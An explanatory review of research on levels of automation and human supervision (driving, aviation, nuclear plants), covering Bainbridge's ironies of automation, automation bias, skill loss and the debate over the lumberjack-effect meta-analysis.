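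The procedure puts these questions in a sensible order, and starting with the person corrects the habit of automating whatever the technology allows. But it leaves the main trade-offs to the designer, including how much awareness a controller may lose in exchange for a lighter workload and how rare a bad turn must be. Endsley and Kaber found that automated execution improved normal performance but worsened recovery, so a designer would still have to decide how much extra routine performance justifies a slower recovery, and would need to know how often failures will happen.

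The procedure also requires designers to forecast human performance in a system that doesn't exist yet, and Price expected them never to have those data. The GSAW slides, adapting a list by Sheridan, include a related complaint about the advice to find the best combination of human and automatic control for a system's explicit objectives: "Don't we wish we always had explicit system objectives!"

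### Levels in cars, weapons, aircraft and drilling

The most familiar scale today is the six levels of driving automation that SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines in its standard J3016. At level 0, the driver does all the sustained driving. At level 1, the system either steers or controls speed, and at level 2 it does both while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the system does all the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when asked. At level 4, the system does not need a driver to take over within its permitted conditions, and at level 5 it can drive anywhere a person could.

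This scale also combines several choices. The step from level 1 to 2 automates another control task, the step from 2 to 3 changes who watches the road, the step from 3 to 4 changes who responds when something goes wrong, and the step from 4 to 5 removes the limits on where the car can drive. A level 4 shuttle limited to a university campus therefore ranks above a level 3 car that can drive itself on motorways in several countries. The higher level means that nobody on the shuttle has to be ready to take over, but it does not measure how much driving each vehicle can do.

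Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the 2016 edition of the standard excludes automated emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, although both affect a car's speed or direction. These systems intervene only briefly, while the levels describe sustained driving, so a car classed as level 0 can brake hard without its driver's consent, which would be level 7 or above on the ten-level scale. The exclusion simplifies the classification but leaves out some of the moments when the machine has the most authority over the driver.

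The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the department stop using levels of autonomy. It proposed a framework that spells out how people and computers divide particular functions, since the division can change between phases of a mission. The board reasoned that a system can be at several levels at once, with a person controlling some functions while others run alone. It also thought that levels drew attention to the computer and away from its work with the operator. Cummings made a similar point about several levels in one mission at the workshop that the National Academies summarised.

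Several airlines' policies at first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy, according to a 2013 report on flight-path automation for the US Federal Aviation Administration, quoted by Jamieson and Skraaning. After training crews and flying with these definitions, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle, the flight director (which shows them how to steer) and the flight management system independently and in different combinations. A pilot can steer by hand while the automatic throttle controls speed, or control the throttle while the autopilot steers, and neither arrangement is clearly the higher level. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination for the situation.

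Gawron reports that some operators still recognise a hierarchy of three levels in aircraft: flying by hand, using the autopilot with short-term guidance from the crew, and leaving the autopilot and flight management computer in charge for hours. Such a coarse scale may work because it describes common ways of flying without trying to cover every combination.

The drilling industry considered levels before designing its systems. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in 2014, Clinton Chapman of the oilfield company Schlumberger said that a technical group on drilling automation had reviewed both the 1978 and the 1999 scales over five or six meetings. He asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was in the audience, checked that he had understood, Chapman replied that the group considered levels an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for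 designing drilling automation. One unanswered question at a workshop, reported by two critics of levels, is weak evidence about a whole industry, but these engineers had studied the scales at length and had good reason to want a method that worked.

When Jamieson and Skraaning worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants, they faced questions that levels of automation didn't help them answer. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with a single one that represented the rest, and whether one crew member should communicate with it or the whole crew should follow the exchange. A level describes one person using one machine, so it leaves out the rest of the crew.

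### The case for a shared vocabulary

Defenders of the scales make modest claims for them. Sheridan writes in his book that the levels in the 1978 report were never intended as guidance for system design. Cummings grants that the scales are imperfect, but says they helped engineers picture the range of possible designs and gave them a language for discussing competing philosophies. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, Kaber calls level-based models "handy" and would keep them until something better is available. Levels also appear in official guidance. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its human factors design standard, includes an exhibit of levels of automation "from high to low".

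The scale is useful as a vocabulary. Before 1978, an engineer could easily describe conflict software as automated without saying whether a controller had to approve each turn. Engineers can now easily distinguish software that waits for the controller's approval from software that acts unless the controller vetoes it, a difference that matters a great deal to the controller.

Levels cause problems when people treat them as targets. Cummings told the workshop that her engineering students take levels literally and, if someone mentions a level five, will "design to level five". Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, cites researchers who consider levels vital for comparing systems. He also cites the coactive design researcher Bradshaw and his colleagues, who regard discrete levels as meaningless at best and dangerous at worst.

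Pittman adds that existing scales describe a system as its designers specified it, but it may be more or less autonomous in use. He proposes to estimate a machine's level by observing its actions and comparing them with a table of human ones. He has outlined but not tested this method, and it would struggle to detect decision authority. The airliner makes the same 20-degree turn at levels 4, 5, 6 and 7, so an observer who sees only the turn can't tell whether the controller chose it, approved it, failed to veto it or heard about it afterwards.

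Designers can avoid much of this confusion by writing out the choices the number combines. A specification for the conflict software might require it to show one recommended turn and two alternatives, send the recommended turn after 30 seconds unless the controller objects, and report when the pilot has complied. Testers could check each requirement separately. The designers would still need evidence about whether a controller who has watched the software make good choices all morning is likely to catch a bad choice in 30 seconds.

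## What supervising a machine does to the supervisor

A controller who supervises conflict software may be less able to catch a bad turn than one who chooses the turns herself. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation. It deals mainly with control rooms in process plants, such as chemical works, and takes some examples from flight decks.

Lisanne Bainbridge's argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) starts with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as he can. The operators keep the tasks he could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. They also have to watch the automation and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

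Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without practice. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, such as a higher temperature, they make few adjustments and the process gets there smoothly, while inexperienced operators overshoot and correct repeatedly. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like an inexperienced one, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from a fault or from his own corrections.

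An operator who takes over from a computer also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. In an emergency, the operator doesn't have that time. The process is probably already behaving strangely, so he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual, and he is likely to have neither.

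Some of the difficulty of supervising a machine follows from how the work is divided. If a designer automates everything he can specify, the operator is left with the tasks he could not specify. If people take over only when something is wrong, they never get an easy takeover. The claims that operators' attention lapses, that they lose track of the process, that they stop questioning the machine and that their skills fade enough to matter are empirical, and any of them could be false for a particular job. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice. Operators of the most reliable systems get the least, so she thought those systems might need the greatest investment in training.

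Bainbridge also argued on logical grounds that monitoring a computer's decisions is "an impossible task". If designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster and take more into account than a person can, so nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules. An operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. But if the designer installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no obvious grounds for rejecting a decision.

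That goes too far, because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. A controller who could not calculate the most efficient turn may still see that the proposed turn leads into the path of a third airliner. She may also know something the software doesn't, such as a pilot's report of a storm. Bainbridge's argument holds where a person has no quicker way to check the answer and no independent information, and designers can find out beforehand whether this is so.

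### Accidents after a takeover

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 tribute that reuses Bainbridge's title, Barry Strauch compares her predictions with accidents. He had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents. In one case, the captain and staff captain of a cruise ship entered the wrong sea state into an automated navigation system. When the ship began to wander, they tried to silence the alarms by raising the steering limit, which let the ship turn more sharply. They then handed over to the second mate and left the bridge.

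As the turns grew, the mate took manual control, as operators are generally advised to do. His steering set off increasingly violent turns. The ship heeled to 24 degrees, and the accident injured 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

The growing swings match Bainbridge's description closely, but it isn't clear that faded skill caused them. The mate did not know which settings his superiors had chosen, and investigators also blamed inadequate training in the navigation system. A handful of accidents also can't show how often takeovers fail, since successful ones rarely lead to an investigation.

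### Watching for rare events

Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention to something that rarely changes. Citing research that Mackworth published in 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The limit therefore applies more to a controller watching software handle a quiet night than to one directing heavy traffic.

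Bainbridge concluded that alarms have to do this kind of monitoring, although someone then has to notice when an alarm fails. She was sceptical of two other remedies. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail more often would give operators something to detect, but they would stop trusting it.

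Alarms don't help if people misinterpret them. In 2010, an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in a control centre in Canada. According to Strauch, the operators attributed them for more than 17 hours to a break in the flow of oil inside the pipe. They twice started the pumps to close the supposed gap, which forced more oil out through the rupture. The supervisors they called in accepted the same explanation. The operators knew about the alarms throughout, so inattention was not the problem.

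Automation can also conceal a fault from an attentive person. Strauch describes a Boeing 747 that lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The autopilot steered increasingly hard against the uneven thrust until it reached its limit and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a spiralling dive. The crew recovered and landed in San Francisco. Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by compensating for it until it is beyond control. The case fits that warning better than it fits the half-hour limit, which Strauch partly uses it to illustrate. Bainbridge's remedy was to have the automation monitor for unusual changes and make its failures obvious.

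### Losing track of the process

People can keep looking at a display and still lose their understanding of what is happening. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, software that recommends decisions by applying an expert's rules. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed. People who had relied on it took longer to make decisions by themselves, and this delay was associated with lower situation awareness. The loss of awareness depended largely on how much control they had kept.

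Endsley and Kiris concluded that people were less aware of the situation under automation most likely because they had shifted from active to passive processing. A driver who receives a recommended route, for example, can accept it without comparing the roads, which they would have to do if they planned the route themselves. In an earlier experiment that Strauch describes, Wickens and Kessel similarly found that operators detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one.

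Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. The students in Kaber and Endsley's experiment had better situation awareness when the computer selected the targets. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) cites studies in which automation improved awareness among drivers who had a reason to stay attentive. Not having to steer probably left them more capacity to look around. The effect on awareness therefore depends largely on what people do with the attention that automation frees. Designers often automate a task so that the operator can do something else, and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) warns that this makes people more likely to neglect the automation.

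Supervisors can also lose track of the machine's mode, meaning which of its functions and settings are active. A driver who sees the road perfectly well might still take her hands off the wheel because she thinks the car is steering, when only the cruise control is on.

### Accepting bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (2023), a preprint that reviews the experiments, discusses it as overreliance and distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. If baggage-scanning software misses a knife and the screener therefore doesn't search the bag, she makes an error of omission. If the software reports a knife that isn't there and she acts on the report, she makes an error of commission.

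The review describes an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which participants matched friendly units against enemy units on a simulated battlefield. They worked either from basic information about the possible pairings or with an aid that recommended the best pairings but was sometimes wrong. The aid improved their decisions when its recommendations were right, but they made wrong decisions on the trials where it was unreliable.

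Following the machine can still be sensible overall. Suppose that software gives the right answer in 95 of 100 cases and a person working alone does so in 80. If she always follows the software, she makes 5 mistakes. If she overrules it whenever she disagrees, she makes 20. She can make fewer than 5 only by recognising when she is right and the software is wrong. An employer who hired her to catch the software's errors, but measures only her average accuracy, may therefore be satisfied with her even if she never catches one.

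Counting how often people accept a machine's errors isn't enough to demonstrate automation bias. A screener who misses a knife that the software also missed might have missed it without the software. An experiment needs a comparison group that sees the same cases without the software's advice.

Overload doesn't fully explain the problem. Mosier and colleagues found both kinds of error among pilots managing several tasks in a simulator, but the review also cites omission errors in reading mammograms, which is a single task. Fewer tasks could give a radiologist more time to look, but she might still not check the areas the software has left unmarked.

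### Losing skill

In 1958, Ammons and colleagues reported a laboratory test of skill loss. People practised keeping a model plane level and pointed straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off target. When they came back one to two years later, they performed worse in their first 15 minutes than they had at the end of practice.

Other experiments that de Winter and colleagues cite found that people generally retain this kind of continuous control well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner. A pilot who rarely flies by hand might therefore still hold the aircraft steady but hesitate over the order of actions in an emergency. Bainbridge worried about the loss of both skills, particularly the timing and size of an operator's adjustments.

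The people in these experiments had stopped doing a task altogether. A pilot who supervises an autopilot still sees the instruments and makes some landings by hand, so her skill may fade more slowly. According to de Winter and colleagues, direct evidence of skill loss from automation is scarce. A good test would have to keep one group of pilots away from automation for a long time while another group used it, and few working pilots could agree to that. The 2023 preprint cites evidence of decline in fine manual flying and in flight planning.

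The evidence that relying on automation weakens manual skill is mostly correlational, and weak skill can also lead people to rely on automation. Strauch describes the captain of a turboprop that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994. He had failed his first flight examination to become a first officer, partly because of difficulties with instrument approaches, and later failed his first examination to captain that aircraft. A colleague reported that he typically let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. On the final flight, in snow, the autopilot held the correct path, but the captain had to control the speed himself and let it fall until the aircraft stalled. His weaknesses predated his reliance on the autopilot, which concealed them. A survey finding that the heaviest users of autopilots fly worst by hand would therefore not show that autopilots had made them worse.

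### Keeping control of the weapon

One possible compromise is to automate the preparation of a decision and leave the final action to a person. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with twelve pilots in a flight simulator. They had to follow a flight path, correct lights and gauges that moved out of range, and attack targets on the ground.

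In three manual trials, the pilots did everything. In a partly automated trial, the computer found and identified each target, and the pilot released the weapon. In a fully automated trial, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots knew they would have to report how many targets the computer had destroyed correctly, which gave them a reason to keep watching. In both automated trials, the computer selected the wrong weapon for the last target.

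The pilots followed the path most accurately under full automation, less accurately under partial automation and least accurately under manual control. They responded to the lights and gauges faster under partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than under full automation (3.81 seconds). Neither average differed significantly from the average under manual control.

Hancock concluded that the performance results support leaving weapon release to the pilot. The support is weak, because the pilots were half a second faster on the gauges but flew somewhat less accurately, and he acknowledged that these effects are hard to weigh against each other. Both differences between partial and full automation were also barely statistically significant. With twelve pilots, the test statistic has to exceed about 2.20, and it was 2.28 for the gauges and 2.25 for the flight path.

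He had also expected full automation to feel more burdensome, because the pilots would be responsible for an attack they did not directly control, but their workload ratings showed no significant difference. A pilot failed to notice the computer's mistake only once. But the automated trials lasted six minutes, with about one target a minute, which is far too short and busy to reveal a decline in vigilance. They do not show how well a pilot would supervise the same weapon at the end of a long, uneventful patrol.

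A better reason to leave the release to the pilot is that someone must answer for it. Hancock notes that a decision to fire can quickly become a political one.

### Taking over a car

Researchers have measured takeovers most extensively in cars. At level 3 on the SAE scale, drivers may stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals them to. De Winter and colleagues cite a review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over, and another of 189 studies on the design of the warnings.

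A car travelling at 120 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres every second, so a driver who takes three seconds longer to respond travels another 100 metres. Bainbridge cites an observation by Ephrath and Young that operators need time to switch from monitoring to controlling even when they choose the moment themselves. A driver who was reading a message has a bigger change to make, because she was not monitoring the road at all.

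But a fast response isn't necessarily a good one. A driver can swerve as soon as she hears a warning, without knowing whether there is a car beside her. If the experimenter measures only how soon she turns the wheel, she will score well. Bainbridge pointed out that an operator who has to act quickly can only act on minimal information. The second mate on the cruise ship also intervened promptly. A useful test would record whether the driver looks before changing lanes, how sharply she steers and how long she takes to drive steadily again.

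Bainbridge's advice for process plants suggests when a car should ask its driver for help. She thought people could take over if the process could safely wait several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If a failure would develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. By this standard, a car should ask its driver to take over before a motorway exit several minutes away, but should brake by itself for a lorry that has stopped just ahead.

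### Sharing control or trading it

In level 3 driving, the person and the machine trade control, meaning they do the same task at different times. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished this in 1978 from sharing control, in which both do the task at the same time. De Winter and colleagues debate whether trading or sharing is better for cars, and focus on a form of sharing where the driver feels the automation's guidance as a force on the steering wheel. She can follow the force or push against it, and her steering and the automation's both affect where the car goes.

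Sharing and trading control can be combined. A driver might share the steering with a system whose guidance she feels through the wheel, while trading control of the speed with cruise control. Emergency braking is also a form of trading, but the car takes control without the driver's permission.

Supporters of shared control argue that it keeps the driver in the loop. She can feel what the automation is about to do and may catch a mistake before it becomes dangerous. She also keeps steering, so she has less opportunity to lose the skill. Critics argue that she gains less from the automation because she still has to drive. De Winter and Dodou had earlier found that sharing control improves performance only slightly compared with manual driving. Supporters reply that its purpose is to keep people involved for when the automation reaches its limits.

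The debaters agree that trading control works better in simple environments and sharing it works better in moderately complex ones. An empty motorway would favour trading, while a road with merging traffic might favour sharing. The rule is plausible, but by 2022 only a few studies had compared the two directly, so it depends more on the judgement of three specialists than on measurements.

Shared control also applies to fewer tasks than its name suggests. It requires an action that a person and a machine can each perform in part, as when a driver and a car both apply force to a steering wheel. A pilot and a computer can't divide the release of a missile in this way. De Winter and colleagues' definition also excludes software that only warns or advises, because the person then decides and acts alone. Shared steering can keep a driver physically involved, but it doesn't show how to keep a controller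 thinking about the turns her software recommends.

### Practice, training and transparency

Bainbridge's most direct remedy for fading skill was a short period of manual control in every shift, or time on a simulator if that was impractical. Later experiments alternated automated and manual periods. According to the National Academies, this reduced workload, made people more engaged while they had control, improved the joint performance of person and machine, and helped people retain their skills. Their review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so an airline can't use it to work out how many manual landings a pilot needs each month.

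Either the system or the person can decide when to change the level of automation. The few studies on this have generally found lower workload and better performance when the person decides. But in an emergency, when the person would most need the change, they may be too busy to make it.

Simulators can reproduce only faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies for extreme situations rather than specific responses. She considered it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation.

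Transparency means showing people what the machine is doing and why. The National Academies caution that it helps only once the operator is paying attention to the machine. Bainbridge argued that if an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. The extra checking can also make performance worse. This happened with a computer aid in a 1980 study by Ephrath that she cites, because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

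The National Academies found that intermediate levels of automation give people better situation awareness than full automation does, but the improvement is generally too small to overcome the problems of being out of the loop.

Where stopping is simple and inexpensive, Bainbridge preferred to let the process shut itself down, so that nobody has to take over in a hurry. Air-traffic software can't stop two airliners in mid-air. Its designers could instead require controllers to choose the turns themselves for part of each shift, in ordinary traffic, and accept that some of those turns will be slower or less efficient than the software's.

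## Whether more automation makes failures worse

If watching a machine work makes a supervisor less able to take over, automating more of the work may make her even less able. An air traffic controller whose software only warns of conflicts still works out every turn herself, but if the software also sends the turns, she may not have worked one out for months when it breaks down. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that as automation increases, people and machines together perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails.

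The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Three of the four researchers behind it later defended it against critics in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). "DOA" stands for degree of automation, a measure of how much is automated overall.

### Pooling 18 experiments

The experiments covered tasks as different as aviation and process control, so the researchers ranked the versions of the automation within each experiment rather than averaging times or error counts across experiments. A version ranked higher if it had a higher level of automation at the same stage, automated a later stage, or both. No experiment in the set compared a high level at an early stage with a low level at a late one, so the researchers did not have to decide which counts as more automation.

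They then ranked the results, treating two versions as tied unless they differed significantly, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from +1, when two rankings agree completely, to −1, when one reverses the other. Suppose one version of the conflict software highlights converging aircraft, a second predicts conflicts and a third recommends turns. If controllers do significantly better with the third version than with either of the others, and those two don't differ significantly, tau is 0.82 whether the third version saves two seconds or two minutes.

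The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | As automation increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Workload, as rated by participants | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |

The benefit in routine work is the most secure result. Performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it. Situation awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and did not differ significantly in four. The average was only just significant. The workload result looks weaker than reported. The researchers gave a probability of .056 that chance alone would produce such an average, but their test statistic of 1.28 from 12 experiments corresponds to about .11.

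The researchers had hoped to find a degree of automation up to which routine performance improves without making failures worse. They found no such point, and concluded that each increase in automation seems to add some risk. They did find what looked like a boundary between automation that only gathers or analyses information and automation that also helps to select an action. In the six experiments that included versions on both sides of this boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The researchers therefore recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would have serious consequences.

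This is the meta-analysis's most useful advice for designers, but there is too little evidence to establish it. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same research group. The boundary is still plausible, because someone who still chooses the turns has a reason to keep track of the traffic.

"Breakdown" also has a narrow meaning here, covering only cases where the automation stopped altogether and people had to do the task by hand. The researchers counted following wrong advice, or missing something the automation had missed, as a loss of situation awareness. The −0.34 therefore applies when an air traffic controller's software goes blank, but not when it recommends a turn into the path of a third aircraft.

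### Experiments with professionals

Most participants in the experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning looked separately at the four experiments with other participants and found little of the pattern in them. Pilots in a realistic flight simulator did better at routine work with more automation. Air-traffic controllers and one group of military personnel showed no significant difference, and another military group, whose task lay outside their expertise, did worse. Only two of the four experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and neither found a significant effect.

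A tau of zero can conceal a trend, though, because of the ranking method. One of the military experiments had six participants and the other had three at each level of automation. In both, performance tended to be worse with high automation, though in one of them this was when the automation was unreliable. The 20 air-traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid. None of these trends reached significance, so they support the effect only weakly, but they don't count against it. The meta-analysis also cites the experiment with pilots as an example of the trade-off, although it has no breakdown score for them, presumably because their automation kept running but gave bad advice.

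Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, revisited four simulator studies of nuclear plant operation. In one from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and operators supported it when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when an operator had lost track of the process and found 17 probable cases. After specialists examined these, the researchers concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. But the study did not vary the degree of automation, so it can't show whether operators would have done better with less.

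A study from 1998 raises doubts about whether automation in a real plant can be ranked at all. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had developed six scenarios and classified them by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification by counting how often and for how long automatic controllers, protections and programs were active, and how often operators replaced them by hand. Depending on the formula they used, they could justify almost any classification. Ranking automation in a plant is harder than ranking three versions of one decision aid, because many automatic devices work at once and the operators' tasks change along with them.

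The other two studies, both from 2002, tested computerised procedures, which guide operators through the steps of a task. In the first, more automation made routine performance more efficient but had no significant effect on workload, awareness or performance during failures. The participants were mostly engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the system. The sample was evidently small, so the lack of significant effects is only weak evidence that automation made no difference to these measures.

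### The nuclear crews

The second of these experiments is at the centre of the dispute. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) present it as a test of the lumberjack effect. Eight licensed crews carried out procedures in a simulator of a whole nuclear plant at four degrees of automation, from manual execution to the most automated version of the system.

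Each scenario began with a test of the pressure relief system, in which the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves over about half an hour. One pilot valve failed, leaving a relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve. The plant then had a disturbance, such as a leak or the loss of a cooling pump, and later the reactor shut down automatically. Both events used the relief system, so the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again before the plant lost too much heat and coolant.

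The researchers measured crews' response times, performance and self-rated workload. To assess situation awareness, they asked operators after each scenario how important various process measurements had been, and compared their answers with specialists' answers.

Response times, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between the four degrees of automation. Awareness rose with automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. But the operators reported more difficulty working with the system and staying in the loop when it was more automated. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the effect to complex work, writing that it "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

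### Five objections

Wickens and colleagues welcomed an experiment with professionals but raised five objections to this conclusion.

One objection is that a valve had failed, while the procedure system had not. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when an aid disappears or gives bad advice. If an aid keeps working while operators deal with a fault elsewhere, more automation might well help them. The objection largely holds, because the meta-analysis measured performance after the automation itself broke down. But the stuck valve also kept the procedure system from moving on to its next step, so from the operators' point of view, the automation had stopped being useful.

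Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment did not measure routine performance, which Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged. Without that measure, the experiment could not show whether more automation helped crews in routine work, though it could still test whether it hurt them in a failure. But when Jamieson and Skraaning summarised the experiment in 2018, they listed its finding of no effect on performance under routine work and left the column for breakdowns blank. If the researchers themselves could classify the same task either way, the experiment is a poor test of a claim about how routine work and failure differ.

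The third complaint was that asking operators about importance at the end of a scenario tests their general knowledge of the plant as well as their awareness of its current state. An operator may know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open, so a higher score doesn't show that operators were following events better. This is a sound objection to treating the rise in awareness scores as a refutation, but the meta-analysis also measured awareness somewhat loosely, inferring its loss from several kinds of mistake.

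Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a difference in performance. Wickens and colleagues argued that anyone who claims an effect is absent has to show that the experiment could have detected it, which was a fair criticism of the original analysis. The researchers then added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance (p = .78 and .70). They put the chance of detecting an effect in the larger dataset at 94 percent. That figure depends on the size of the effect, but the extra data weaken the objection considerably. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, used similar methods and found benefits from making some automation more transparent, so simulator studies of this kind can detect effects.

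The last objection was that the operators' ratings fitted the lumberjack effect and deserved more weight. The ratings were clear enough statistically. Experienced operators may also notice that they are close to losing control before their performance suffers, which a designer would want to know. But the lumberjack effect is about how people perform, and the ratings may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the system or dislike of it. The ratings are a reason to look for a decline in performance, but the experiment did not find one.

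Jamieson and Skraaning did not soften their sceptical conclusion in their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020). The evidence better fits the view of Wickens and colleagues, who had called the question open. The experiment casts doubt on a general rule that more automation makes failures harder for experts to handle, but its crews never faced a procedure system that went blank or gave them a wrong step.

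### What counts as a failure

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers define "failure". Skraaning and Jamieson, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), argue that the definitions have been too narrow or too broad, and use three aviation events to challenge the narrow one. They also propose a classification of automation failures, which drew fifteen commentaries.

The classification separates three kinds of problems the conflict software could have. The program might crash, which is an elementary failure. It might correctly calculate a turn from a wrong altitude supplied by radar, which is a systemic failure. Or it might switch into a mode the controller doesn't know about, which is a breakdown in the interaction between them. A controller who sees a blank screen knows she has to take over, but a turn based on a wrong altitude looks like any other turn.

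*Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) offers a complementary classification based on Rasmussen's distinction between skills, rules and knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, because automation that performs as designed can still lead to an accident.

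In a commentary on the nuclear experiment, one defender of the lumberjack effect accepted that the stuck valve represented many real automation failures, and so gave up the first of the five objections. The defender also raised a new objection, that crews who had met one stuck valve would hardly be surprised by the next. This matters because the harm should be greatest on the first failure, according to NASA slides summarizing the effect. The researchers replied that crews did not simply learn the solution, since some never found it and others took very different amounts of time to apply it. This shows that the task remained difficult, but it doesn't show that later failures were as unexpected as the first.

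The two sides also disagree about how general the effect is supposed to be. Its defenders treat it as a tendency that training, clear displays or a lack of competing tasks can hide in a particular experiment, and they cite accidents as evidence that it occurs outside the laboratory. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction that an experiment can contradict. The claim that it is a tendency is easier to believe but less useful to a designer, who needs to know whether the effect will appear in her system and can't learn from accident reports how likely that is.

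One commentary proposed using Bayesian tests. With a conventional test, a non-significant result can mean either that automation had no effect or that the study had too few crews to detect one. A Bayesian test compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the results are ten times as probable if automation makes no difference as under a specified alternative.

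A Bayesian test requires researchers to specify what effects they expect under the alternative hypothesis. Data from eight crews might provide good evidence against a delay of two minutes but almost none against a delay of five seconds. Skraaning and Jamieson worry that such starting assumptions are subjective, which is a reason to agree on them before the next experiment. Bayesian tests would make the existing nuclear results easier to interpret, but results from a stuck valve still wouldn't be evidence about failures of the procedure system.

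The exchange produced no new experiment in which professionals lose an aid without warning at several degrees of automation. In 2024, the nuclear researchers were studying how operators respond to systemic failures, so the dispute still depended largely on data from crews who had been in the simulator in 2002.

### Refine the levels or drop them

The nuclear dispute grew out of an argument over whether to keep levels of automation at all. David Kaber, who had tested a ten-level scale with Mica Endsley, started that argument with a paper that acknowledged conflicting results from individual experiments. He wanted researchers to build more detailed models of what people and machines do at each level.

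In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argued that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and adding detail in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Endsley also defended levels as useful to designers.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help, because they suspected that the concepts were faulty and that more facts would not fix them. They suggested that researchers at least consider dropping the framework, even without a replacement. But they accepted that the meta-analysis supports predictions for simple work, such as laboratory tasks that students learn in a few hours.

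Forecasts based on levels of automation don't become reliable just because alternatives such as interdependence analysis don't forecast performance either. Finer levels would also need more experiments, since each new distinction adds versions to compare, and researchers have had trouble finding enough professionals to compare four versions.

Levels of automation are a useful vocabulary whether or not more automation makes failures worse for experts (the lumberjack effect), so the evidence doesn't require abandoning them. But it doesn't support using a system's level to predict how a trained crew will cope with a failure.

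### Why a confirmed effect would not choose a design

Even if future experiments confirm that more automation helps professionals in routine work but makes failures worse (the lumberjack effect), designers would still have to weigh the benefit against the harm.

Let design A be conflict software that recommends turns, and design B be software that sends them. The costs here are invented. Each time the software handles a conflict, A costs 10 points if it works and 100 if it fails, while B costs 6 if it works and 500 if it fails. B therefore shows the lumberjack effect strongly. If both designs fail with probability *p*, their average costs are:

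A: 10(1 − *p*) + 100*p*

B: 6(1 − *p*) + 500*p*

The two are equal when 4(1 − *p*) = 400*p*, so *p* is 1/101. B is better only if failures are rarer than about 1 in 100.

| How often the software fails | Average cost of A | Average cost of B | Cheaper design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 | 6.5 | B |
| 1 in 100 | 10.90 | 10.94 | A, barely |
| 1 in 50 | 11.8 | 15.9 | A |
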